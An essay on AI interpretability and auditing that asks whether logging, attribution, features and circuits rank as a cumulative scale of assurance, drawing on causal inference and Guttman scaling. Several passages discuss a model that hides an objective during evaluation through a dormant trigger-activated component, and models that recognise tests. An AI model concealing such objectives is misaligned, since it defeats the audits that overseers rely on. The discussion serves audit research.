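# Do the kinds of interpretability evidence form a cumulative scale of assurance?

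## Four kinds of evidence and the claim that they form an order

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as finding out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing looks only at outputs. Engineers choose how a neural network learns, but they don't write the billions of numbers that training produces, and reading those numbers doesn't explain what the network does. Finding out why it gave a particular answer requires a method for getting from the numbers to a statement that a person can check.

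Auditors and regulators hope to gain assurance from such methods, meaning justified confidence, open to inspection by others, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. A developer's private conviction does not qualify, however well founded, because nobody else can inspect it. Assurance for one use may not hold for another, since a chat model that is acceptable as a homework helper may be unacceptable in a hospital. A safety claim may be true and still be what *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls fragile, which means that an independent party cannot reproduce the check behind it or that the claim goes further than the structure of the evidence allows.

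People often rank four kinds of evidence about the inside of a model, with logging at the bottom, then attribution, then features, and circuits at the top. In this claimed order, each kind contains the one before it and gives more assurance. If the order were right, the four kinds would form what statisticians call a cumulative scale, a set of yes/no items in which passing a harder item implies passing every easier one. An auditor could then judge how far to trust a system by the highest kind of evidence its developer had produced, and a regulator could write "feature-level evidence or better" into a rule.

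### One refusal, followed through the four kinds

Suppose that a user asks a chat model how to make a nerve agent, and the model replies that it cannot help. The model has split the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced and computes new ones. These intermediate numbers are the activations. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, who also use refusal as their running example, an input x passes through L layers like this:

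a⁽⁰⁾ = x, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L, y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

Here f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation of layer l and y is the output, from which the system picks the next token of its reply.

Logging is recording what a system did without explaining it, and the word covers two very different practices. An operational log records events and actions. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. For the refusal, a reviewer would see the time, the request, the reply and the model version, and that the model called no outside tools. If the system also logs its filters, the log could show that a separate filter blocked the request before it reached the model, which no study of the model's layers could reveal. With many such records, the reviewer can count how often the system refuses and check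 whether the rate changed after an update, but nothing in the log explains why.

An activation log records the a⁽ˡ⁾ themselves. For a model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per token at each layer, a request of 100 tokens yields 20 million numbers. A reviewer can't interpret that file by eye, so it is useful only for what analysts can later compute from it. A company that rents a model over the internet can keep an operational log of its own use, but only someone with access to the running network can record activations. "Logging" as the lowest step of the claimed order usually means operational logging, though the other kinds of evidence draw on the activation log.

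Attribution scores how much each input or internal part contributed to a given output. The analyst supplies one request, the model, and a number to explain, such as the score y_r that the model gives to the first token of its refusal. A simple method multiplies each input value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y_r/∂xᵢ

Summing this over the numbers that encode each token gives one score per token. A reviewer typically sees the scores as a heat map of the request, with "nerve agent" dark and "please" pale. The same arithmetic can score a layer or a single component inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects attribution with the question of why a model made one particular decision, and contrasts this with the question of how a model solves a whole class of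 problems. A dark patch over "nerve agent" in this request does not show what the model would do if the user wrote the chemical's formula instead.

The word "feature" has two meanings here. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines explainability as attributing a model's behaviour to "specific features in their inputs", where a feature is part of the request. In the claimed order, a feature is a direction or subspace in a model's activations that people interpret as representing a concept. Analysts commonly find these features in one of two ways.

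The older method is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. The analyst collects many requests, labels each by whether the model refused, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, is near 1 for refusals and near 0 otherwise. The weights w define a direction, and the reviewer receives that direction and the probe's accuracy on requests the analyst held back. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. A probe can still detect things that no operational log contains. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In it, a probe's reading of the intention to refuse fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the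 model had begun its answer.

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. In its basic form it turns h into a long list of feature strengths z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Training makes the following quantity small:

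‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activating many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training may produce tens of thousands of unnamed features. A person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label such as "request for dangerous chemistry". The reviewer therefore receives a catalogue of labels and example texts, along with a list of the features that were active when the model refused.

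Labels can be wrong, so careful work adds an intervention, which means changing an internal value of the model and observing how the output changes. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) selected SAE features whose automatic labels concerned harmful content, ethical reasoning or refusal, and multiplied their strength while the model answered harmful prompts. Multiplying by 1.5 to 2.5 made the answers progressively less toxic, by up to 32% at 2.5, and weakening the features raised toxicity above its normal level. The effect in both directions is decent evidence that the features are involved in safe behaviour. It is weaker evidence that any single label is correct, because the experiment measured toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without refusing anything.

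A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The analyst starts with a behaviour, prompts that bring it out (and usually a matched set that does not), a choice of parts to work with, and a measure of success. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of circuits, follows a common recipe for the remaining steps. It uses gradient-based attribution to build a graph of the important features and the strength of the links between them. It then profiles each feature by the inputs that drive it and the outputs it promotes, and groups features with similar profiles into larger nodes. For the refusal, such a graph might run from the tokens "nerve agent" through a group of features for toxic chemicals to a group for harmful requests, and from there to the words "I can't". The reviewer receives the graph and, if the analyst was thorough, measurements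 of the effect of switching the circuit off.

Producing such a diagram takes a great deal of judgement, even though the result looks like a complete account of the refusal. The same paper calls the present interpretation of circuits an "ad-hoc process" that depends on extensive work by researchers. According to Joshi and colleagues, a circuit study can support the claim that switching these parts off changes the behaviour on the prompts the analyst tried, but not yet the claim that these parts alone produce the behaviour. Circuit explanations are often presented without the checks that would support them, which has prompted proposals such as *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), with its checklist and letter grades for circuit claims.

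For all four kinds of evidence, giving a reviewer the material is not enough. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) states that "access is not the same as usable evidence". It studies audit reports written by language models and measures whether they rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. In the refusal example, a circuit diagram for a request about explosives looks much like one for a request about nerve agents, so a reviewer who received the wrong diagram might well cite it.

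### Where ranked orders appear in writing

Several published orders resemble the claimed one, but each ranks something slightly different.

Seth and Sankarapu use the most explicit scale, which has five levels of access and comes from earlier work on AI audits. Their glossary arranges it "from lightest to most invasive". At the behavioural level, an evaluator sends queries and reads replies. The outside-the-box level adds documents. Grey-box access adds activations, gradients or internal logging, and white-box access adds the full weights, the training data and the training process. The last level, state-embedded, belongs to government bodies with statutory powers. These levels form a real ordinal scale, which Seth and Sankarapu use to measure how far the access that a law presumes exceeds the access that independent evaluators can get. But attribution needs gradients, and probes, SAEs and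 activation logging need activations, so all of them sit at the grey-box level, and a ranking by access cannot separate most of the steps in the claimed order.

Seth and Sankarapu also do not turn their access scale into a scale of evidence. They argue that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives, and they propose a pilot audit of an example claim that a model refuses detailed help with making bioweapons. Besides refusal rates, the developer would supply a probe, a test of which components the refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Each of these three has its own minimum. The probe, for instance, must reach 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They treat none of the three as decisive and look for agreement among them, which would be an odd design if one kind of evidence already contained the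 others. One table in the paper could be misread as a ranking that puts probes above circuits, because its bottom row runs weak, medium, strong, very strong under the headings behavioural, circuit, probe and ablation (switching parts off). The row is most likely a key to the colours, since the caption describes a four-point scale with the same end points.

Other orders use different principles. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that recognise when they are being tested, sets out four layers of evidence. It puts behaviour first, on the grounds that behaviour is what the audit is ultimately about and that outside auditors can access it. Internal signs that the model has recognised a test come later, although the paper grants that they can be the most informative about mechanism when the method has been validated for the property in question. *Frontier AI Auditing*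 (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which are defined by how confident an auditor is in conclusions about a company's safety and security practices rather than by the kind of evidence. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

The published list closest to the four steps is probably the one in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), which gives behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic analysis, in that order. It would match the four steps closely if logging replaced behavioural analysis. However, the figure that presents the list describes the four as "distinct lenses", which implies different views of one object rather than successive steps.

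Explicit rankings by assurance are rarer. At least one safety researcher has ranked three approaches to making interpretability rigorous "in ascending order" of the assurance they might give, but presented this as a personal opinion and noted that each approach has advantages and drawbacks. How rigorous the work is and what kind of evidence it produces are separate questions, since one can do attribution rigorously and circuit analysis sloppily.

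More often, writers imply the order by the sequence in which they present the kinds of evidence. *From "Understanding Neurons" to Production-Ready Interpretability*, a post aimed at businesses, begins with simple tools such as probes, moves on to learned features, then to a form of attribution as a test of causes, and then to a section headed "From features to circuits". LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, automatically rejected it under its rule against text written by language models, so it carries no authority. It still shows how naturally the sequence reads as progress, and how loose the sequence is, since attribution comes after features here.

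The field's history does not support the order either. Barez and colleagues trace the circuits programme to 2020, when its founders described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Much of the ranking's appeal probably comes from that description, because it treats circuits as built from features. But SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024, after researchers had published well-known circuits in language models.

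### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both logs and explanations, but as separate duties. If any rule-maker had adopted the claimed order, the Act would be a likely place to find it. Both duties apply to high-risk systems, which the National Law Review notes include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chat model that refuses a request is covered only when someone builds it into a high-risk use.

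The logging duty, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events relevant to monitoring the system after it reaches the market. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These are operational logs, and Article 12 does not mention activations.

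The duties to explain are spread more widely. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover, "where applicable", the system's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The European Commission's *Annex IV* adds technical documentation for the authorities, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and their rationale, and an assessment of the technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person significantly affected by a decision obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A circuit diagram would be of little use to someone seeking such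 an explanation for a refused loan.

The two sets of duties overlap only in requiring the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Otherwise a provider can satisfy either set and fail the other. For example, a bank's system could keep faultless logs of every decision but come with no usable account of its logic. Neither set requires attribution, features or circuits. The Act separately requires that human overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu complain that a heat map would technically meet this requirement, since the Act sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be.

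The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 13. It lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV documentation in simplified form, and it postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For those products, it also requires the Commission to specify where equally protective sector rules may limit the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 13. No known standard, in the EU or elsewhere, adopts the exact order of logging, attribution, features and circuits.

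### Three claims inside one ranking

No official standard defines what the ranking means. The ranking could still be correct, but people who use it seem to conflate three claims that need different tests.

The claim that the four kinds of evidence form an order can mean three things. The first is that one must already have the lower kinds of evidence to have a higher kind. The method in *ADAG* makes this plausible, since its graph consists of features linked by attribution scores. The second is that higher kinds of evidence support stronger conclusions about the system. The third is that systems with higher kinds of evidence later fail less often.

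One kind of evidence could presuppose another without giving stronger assurance. Suppose that the circuit story about the refusal requires the feature story, so that "the harmful-request feature triggers the refusal" cannot be true unless the feature stands for harmful requests. Then the circuit story can never be more probable than the feature story, because anything that makes the feature story false also makes the circuit story false, and the circuit story could be wrong in other ways too. If an analyst is 90% sure of the scores, 90% sure of the features given the scores, and 90% sure of the circuit given both, the analyst should be about 73% sure of all three together (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The circuit story is "stronger" in the sense that it is more informative about the model, but its dependence on lower steps is a disadvantage for an auditor who wants confidence.

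One kind of evidence could also be stronger than another without presupposing it. An analyst might switch off a dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and find that the model stops refusing on every test prompt. That result supports a firmer conclusion about what the refusal depends on than a heat map does, and the analyst need not have trained an SAE or computed any attribution scores to get it.

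The claim about failures can be true or false whether or not the other two hold. Circuit analysis takes scarce skill and deep access to the model, and the companies that have these also tend to have large testing teams and round-the-clock monitoring. Their systems might fail less often because of the testing and monitoring, even if the circuit analysis contributes nothing. Or the same companies might use their most capable models for the hardest tasks and see more failures, even though every circuit finding was correct. A correct finding can also be irrelevant to the failure that occurs. A perfect account of why a model refuses requests about nerve agents doesn't prevent the model from deleting the wrong database when it works as an agent with access to a company's files.

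## Does a higher kind of evidence logically contain the lower ones?

The best argument for ranking internal evidence above behavioural records comes from Seth and Sankarapu. In their example, one model has no hidden objective and another has one that it conceals during evaluation. Both refuse every dangerous request in the test, so the evaluator gets the same logs for both. Any evidence that could distinguish the models would have to come from inside them.

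The argument needs four premises:

1. The concealing model leaves the same behavioural record as the safe one.
2. A record that two hypotheses predict equally well gives no reason to prefer either.
3. The two models differ internally.
4. At least one available method would give different results on the two models.

The first premise holds for a model that conceals perfectly, but a real one may not. Suppose each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Its chance of passing 300 tests is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record favours the safe model by about 20 to 1. But the evaluator doesn't know the chance of exposure, and if it is zero, even a million clean tests leave the odds unchanged. The second premise is ordinary probability. The third also holds, because if the models would act differently on some request outside the test, they compute different functions, so their weights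 must differ.

The fourth premise is the weak one. A difference among billions of weights may not appear in a heat map or a probe's reading. Suppose the hidden objective depends on a component that stays at zero until a certain phrase appears, and the models are otherwise identical. If no test prompt contains the phrase, even complete activation logs of the tests will be identical for the two models. The argument against behavioural tests then also applies to internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu regard a version of this as the strongest objection to their proposal, since a probe or circuit result can be reproducible and still have nothing to do with the part of the model that matters for safety. They respond by asking for several kinds of evidence together. They would also substantially revise their position if pilot audits showed that internal tests separate aligned models from cleverly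 misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do.

The argument also covers only claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". For the presence of a capability, Seth and Sankarapu count behavioural evidence as sufficient on its own. That seems right, because a model that writes working malware in a test has shown that it can. The argument separates outputs from internals but doesn't rank the kinds of internal evidence, so it doesn't put circuits above features or features above attribution.

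### Pearl's three levels

Causal inference has a hierarchy with proven containment, which gives the claimed order something to measure up to. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define them for a structural causal model. Such a model has background variables with a probability distribution, a set of variables that the model determines, and a function that computes each of these from the others and the background. The levels are:

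- **Association**, P(y | x): how probable y is among cases in which x occurred.
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): how probable y is if someone sets x, overriding whatever normally determines it.
- **Counterfactual**, P(yₓ | x′, y′): how probable it is that y would have occurred under x, in a case where x′ and y′ actually occurred.

Their invented drug example shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. Among treated patients 74% survive, against 32% of the untreated, so the drug looks very effective. But if everyone got the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual level adds that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died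 and killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived.

The questions at each level include those at the level below. A question about association is an intervention question in which nobody intervenes, and an intervention question is a counterfactual question about a single imagined world. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations.

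The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns the opposite direction, whether lower-level facts determine higher-level ones. For a given causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it on all lower-level facts also agrees with it on all higher-level facts. According to the theorem, the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Answering a question at one level therefore generally takes knowledge from that level or above.

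A small example shows why observation is not enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Let U₁ and U₂ be fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, X a treatment and Y recovery. In model A, X = U₁ and Y = U₂. In model B, X = 1 exactly when the coins match, and Y = U₁, except that Y is also 1 when X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. This exception never occurs naturally, because X = 1 only when the coins match. Each combination of X and Y therefore occurs a quarter of the time in both models, so an observer can't tell them apart. But if someone sets X to 1, the exception can occur, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 in model A and 3/4 in model B. The exception works much like the dormant component in the concealing model.

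The containment holds between complete levels but not between single findings. Someone who knows only the 25% and 40% from the drug example cannot work out the 74% and 32%. So even here, someone can have a piece of higher-level evidence without the lower-level evidence, which a cumulative scale would rule out.

### A network is a causal model that the analyst can rerun

The same definitions apply to neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the inputs as the source of randomness, the activations and outputs as the variables that the model determines, and the network's layers as the functions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines an intervention do(Z = z′) as replacing the function that computes an activation Z with the constant z′.

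An engineer can run the same prompt again, whereas a doctor can't go back and try the other treatment on a patient who has died. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows the mechanisms can answer any causal question by simulating them. A network's weights are such a mechanism, but a log of its activations is not.

Researchers disagree about how much this helps with counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and that standard interventions on activations lack the structural model such claims require. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can learn what a model would have answered to another prompt simply by running it on that prompt. He writes that everyone accepts this rule for models that pick their words without randomness.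 He defends it for models that sample at random too, against earlier work that tries to keep the counterfactual answer close to the actual one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise gives fully deterministic models as a simple case where intervention results determine every counterfactual.

Joshi and colleagues' caution looks too strong for raw activations, since the network is itself the structural model and rerunning it with one activation changed shows what would have happened. The caution is much better justified for concepts. The answer to "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" depends on which change in the activations counts as recognition, and rerunning the network can't settle that. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to simplified descriptions of a detailed system, so a concept-level description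 may match everything an analyst observes and still be wrong about interventions.

### Where the four kinds of evidence fall

Joshi and colleagues analyze refusal at all three levels. Let h be the model's internal representation at some layer, and let y indicate whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, the analyst uses a probe to check whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A difference shows only that refusal can be decoded from h.

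At the level of intervention, the analyst replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference supports the claim that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the analyst has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying).

At the counterfactual level, the analyst takes one run in which a jailbreak worked, with prompt x₀, representation h₀ and harmful answer y₀, and looks for a replacement value h̃ for the representation that would have turned that answer into a refusal. Finding one justifies a claim about that run only. An auditor may well find this less useful than the intervention result, which averages over a set of prompts.

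Joshi and colleagues place activation logging, probes, gradient-based attribution, SAE features and their automatic labels at the level of association. Circuit discovery by switching off parts of the model gives intervention effects. On this reading, three of the four kinds of evidence share the bottom level and only circuits are above it, so Pearl's hierarchy supports an order of at most two levels. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, similarly describe explanations added after training as "correlational, approximate" and mechanistic work as "causal, structurally grounded".

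Even the two-step order fails when applied to methods instead of kinds. Attribution by occlusion deletes part of the input and measures the change in output, f(x₀) − f(x₀ without part i). An analyst who deletes "nerve agent" from the request and watches the refusal score fall has intervened on the input. Joshi and colleagues put changed prompts at the intervention level in their table of queries, but in an appendix they classify the occlusion difference as association while explaining why sensitivity at one input can't establish general importance. This limitation is a good reason to restrict the claim to one prompt, but the analyst has still changed the input and observed the result. One could even argue that a gradient is an intervention effect, since it gives the exact result of a very small change.

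Each kind of evidence has versions at both levels:

| Kind | Association | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Activations on ordinary prompts | Outputs for pairs of prompts that differ in one word |
| Attribution | Gradient scores, as Joshi and colleagues classify them | Occlusion |
| Features | Probe accuracy, SAE features, automatic labels | Strengthening or removing a feature |
| Circuits | A graph drawn from gradient scores alone | Switching the circuit off |

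Interventions can also mislead, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two ways this happens. The first is overdetermination. If a request contains both "nerve agent" and "sarin", and either is enough to trigger a refusal, an analyst who deletes them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. The second is that effects don't always chain together. Suppose a word raises an internal danger score from 1 to 2, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 1. Deleting the word lowers the score, and forcing the score to 0 stops the refusal, but deleting the word doesn't stop the refusal. An analyst can therefore verify every link in a circuit's path and still be wrong about the path as a whole.

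### Which kinds depend on which

The four kinds could still form an order of dependence, if nobody could obtain a higher kind without the one below it.

Attribution needs very little logging. Occlusion compares the model's outputs on a prompt and an edited version of that prompt, so a customer with no access to activations can do it. The analyst must know which output to explain, but doesn't need the timestamps, tool calls or version history of an operational log. Gradient attribution needs access to the running network, but not stored activations, because the network computes them as it runs.

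Features can be found without attribution. A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations alone, so its training doesn't measure what anything contributed to an output. Training a probe also requires labels for the activations, but those labels aren't contribution scores.

Analysts can also find circuits without features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a circuit, without mentioning concepts, as a set of neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the search with attention heads, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The analyst runs the model on the sentence, runs it again with the names swapped, copies one head's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the predicted name changes. Repeating this for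 other heads can identify a group that the behaviour depends on.

Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "where-then-what", because the analyst first finds the relevant parts and then works out what they compute. In the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", the analyst proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables. Other circuits do require features from the start, such as the graphs in *ADAG*, whose nodes are features. Most circuit searches also score components one by one to decide which to include, which is a form of attribution for internal parts. But this scoring is a practical shortcut, and in a very small network an analyst can try every possible circuit instead.

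The result is a partial order, in which some items rank above others and some pairs have no ranking. In the list below, an arrow means that the evidence on the right requires what is on the left.

- Outputs for original and edited prompts → occlusion scores
- Gradients → gradient attribution
- Activations → features, from probes or SAEs
- Features + strengths of the links between them → feature circuit
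- Effects of changing components → component circuit
- Component circuit + an interpretation of its parts → explained circuit

Neither attribution nor features requires the other, so neither ranks above the other here. The claimed order most closely fits a feature circuit whose links come from gradients, but even there the two middle steps can come in either order. A component circuit found without any features would count as a Guttman error, a case that passes a harder item on a scale while failing an easier one.

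### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit might still deserve the top place on the scale if it settled how the model produces a behaviour. That depends on identifiability, meaning that only one explanation fits the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which version the network had learned and where it was located.

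For the where-then-what strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average. That makes 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with one another.

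The what-then-where experiment started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out their intermediate steps. A strict intervention test changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs agreed. The search found 159 ways of matching algorithm to network that passed perfectly and could not be reduced further, including matches for both algorithms.

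As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

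These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. They also tested a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. It would be surprising if the problem vanished at scale, but how much circuits disagree in real language models has to be measured.

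Stronger evidence on Pearl's hierarchy doesn't remove the difficulty, since the 159 matches had all passed an intervention test. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a gap between existence (some circuit affects the behaviour, ∃S) and uniqueness (only one does, up to differences that don't matter, ∃!S). SAE features have a similar problem, because many sets of features can score about equally well on the training objective.

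How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only one. The existence of 84 other circuits doesn't weaken the claim that switching off certain components stops the model from refusing. But an auditor who wants to claim that the model has no other route to a dangerous answer needs to rule those circuits out. An operational log entry, such as "The model refused this request at 14:03," makes a modest claim with no competing explanations to rule out. A reliable log is enough to establish that claim, while a circuit diagram can leave its own main claim unresolved.

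## How to test whether items form a cumulative scale

The four kinds of evidence have only a partial logical order, but they could still form a cumulative scale in practice. If nearly every developer that produces circuits also has features, attribution scores and logs, an auditor who sees the circuits can infer the rest, whatever the reason for the pattern. Testing for this pattern requires data on which kinds of evidence each developer has, and social scientists have been developing suitable tests since the 1940s.

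### Guttman's permitted patterns

Tests for a cumulative scale go back to the social scientist Louis Guttman, who constructed attitude scales during the Second World War. In *Stochastic Guttman Order*, Linacre (1992) describes Guttman's ideal as a scale on which you can tell from the number of items a respondent passes which ones they passed. For example, if a test with one problem each in addition, subtraction and multiplication met this ideal, a child who solved two problems must have solved the addition and subtraction ones. According to the encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale*, researchers now almost never build attitude scales Guttman's way, but several later tests still count departures from his ideal.

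For the claimed order, the respondent is an assurance file, meaning the evidence that a developer submits about one system. The four items ask whether the file contains usable logging, attribution, features and circuits, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Four yes/no items allow 16 patterns, and a perfect cumulative scale permits five of them:

| Pattern | Total score | Contents of the file |
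|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | None of the four |
| 1000 | 1 | Logging |
| 1100 | 2 | Logging and attribution |
| 1110 | 3 | Logging, attribution and features |
| 1111 | 4 | All four |

Every other pattern contains at least one Guttman error. A file with the pattern 1010, for example, has features but no attribution, which is possible because features don't require attribution. The coefficients below test whether errors are rare enough for the total score to summarise a file's contents well. They also treat each 0 as evidence that doesn't exist, although a developer may have produced it and left it out of the file.

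### Two ways to count the errors

The coefficient of reproducibility measures how well the permitted patterns reproduce the data:

CR = 1 − errors / (number of files × number of items)

A set of items customarily needs a coefficient of reproducibility (CR) of at least 0.90 to count as a scale, but it is hard to decide what counts as one error. In an invented example of this problem, 14 of 20 files have patterns that a cumulative scale permits and six don't.

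| Pattern | Files | Errors per file, fewest changes | Errors per file, total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1010 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Sum over files** | **20** | **6** | **12** |

The first method, Guttman's, counts the fewest answers that must change to give each file a permitted pattern. Each of the six irregular files needs one change. The 20 files contain 80 answers, so CR = 1 − 6/80 = 0.925, and the items pass.

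The second method compares each file with the permitted pattern that has the same total score. A 1010 file scores 2, so its predicted pattern is 1100, and it has two errors: the missing attribution and the unexpected features. Each of the six irregular files has two errors under this method, so CR = 1 − 12/80 = 0.85. The same items fail.

Linacre explains that the second method avoids an ambiguity in Guttman's rule. Under that rule, a 1010 file is one change away from both 1000 and 1110, so it could belong at level 1 or level 3. According to Linacre, *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) proposed a definition that treats all respondents with the same total score alike, which removes the ambiguity. The widely used statistics packages SAS and SPSS-X adopted the total-score count as their default. But Guttman set the 0.90 threshold using his own, more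 lenient count, so an analyst who applies it to the default output sets a stricter test than he did.

The choice matters to an auditor who wants to judge a system by the highest kind of evidence in its file. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen point out in *The Mokken Scale* (1986) that scoring people by the hardest item they pass amounts to requiring a perfect Guttman pattern. In the example, four files contain circuits but only two of these contain all the lower kinds of evidence, so an auditor who inferred the lower kinds from the circuits would be right half the time.

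### How well would unrelated items do?

Reproducibility can be high simply because most files give the same answer to an item. Of the 20 files, 19 have logging, 10 have attribution, 9 have features and 4 have circuits. Someone who knew only these totals could guess the commoner answer for every file and be right 19 times on logging, 10 on attribution, 11 on features and 16 on circuits. The share of correct guesses is the minimum marginal reproducibility. If pⱼ is the proportion of files that pass item j and there are J items, then

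MMR = (1/J) Σⱼ max(pⱼ, 1 − pⱼ) = (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.80)/4 = 0.70

The coefficient of scalability expresses reproducibility as a share of the possible improvement over that guess:

CS = (CR − MMR) / (1 − MMR)

For the 20 files, the coefficient of scalability is (0.925 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.75 by fewest changes and (0.85 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.50 by total score. The usual minimum is 0.60, so the files again pass by the first method and fail by the second.

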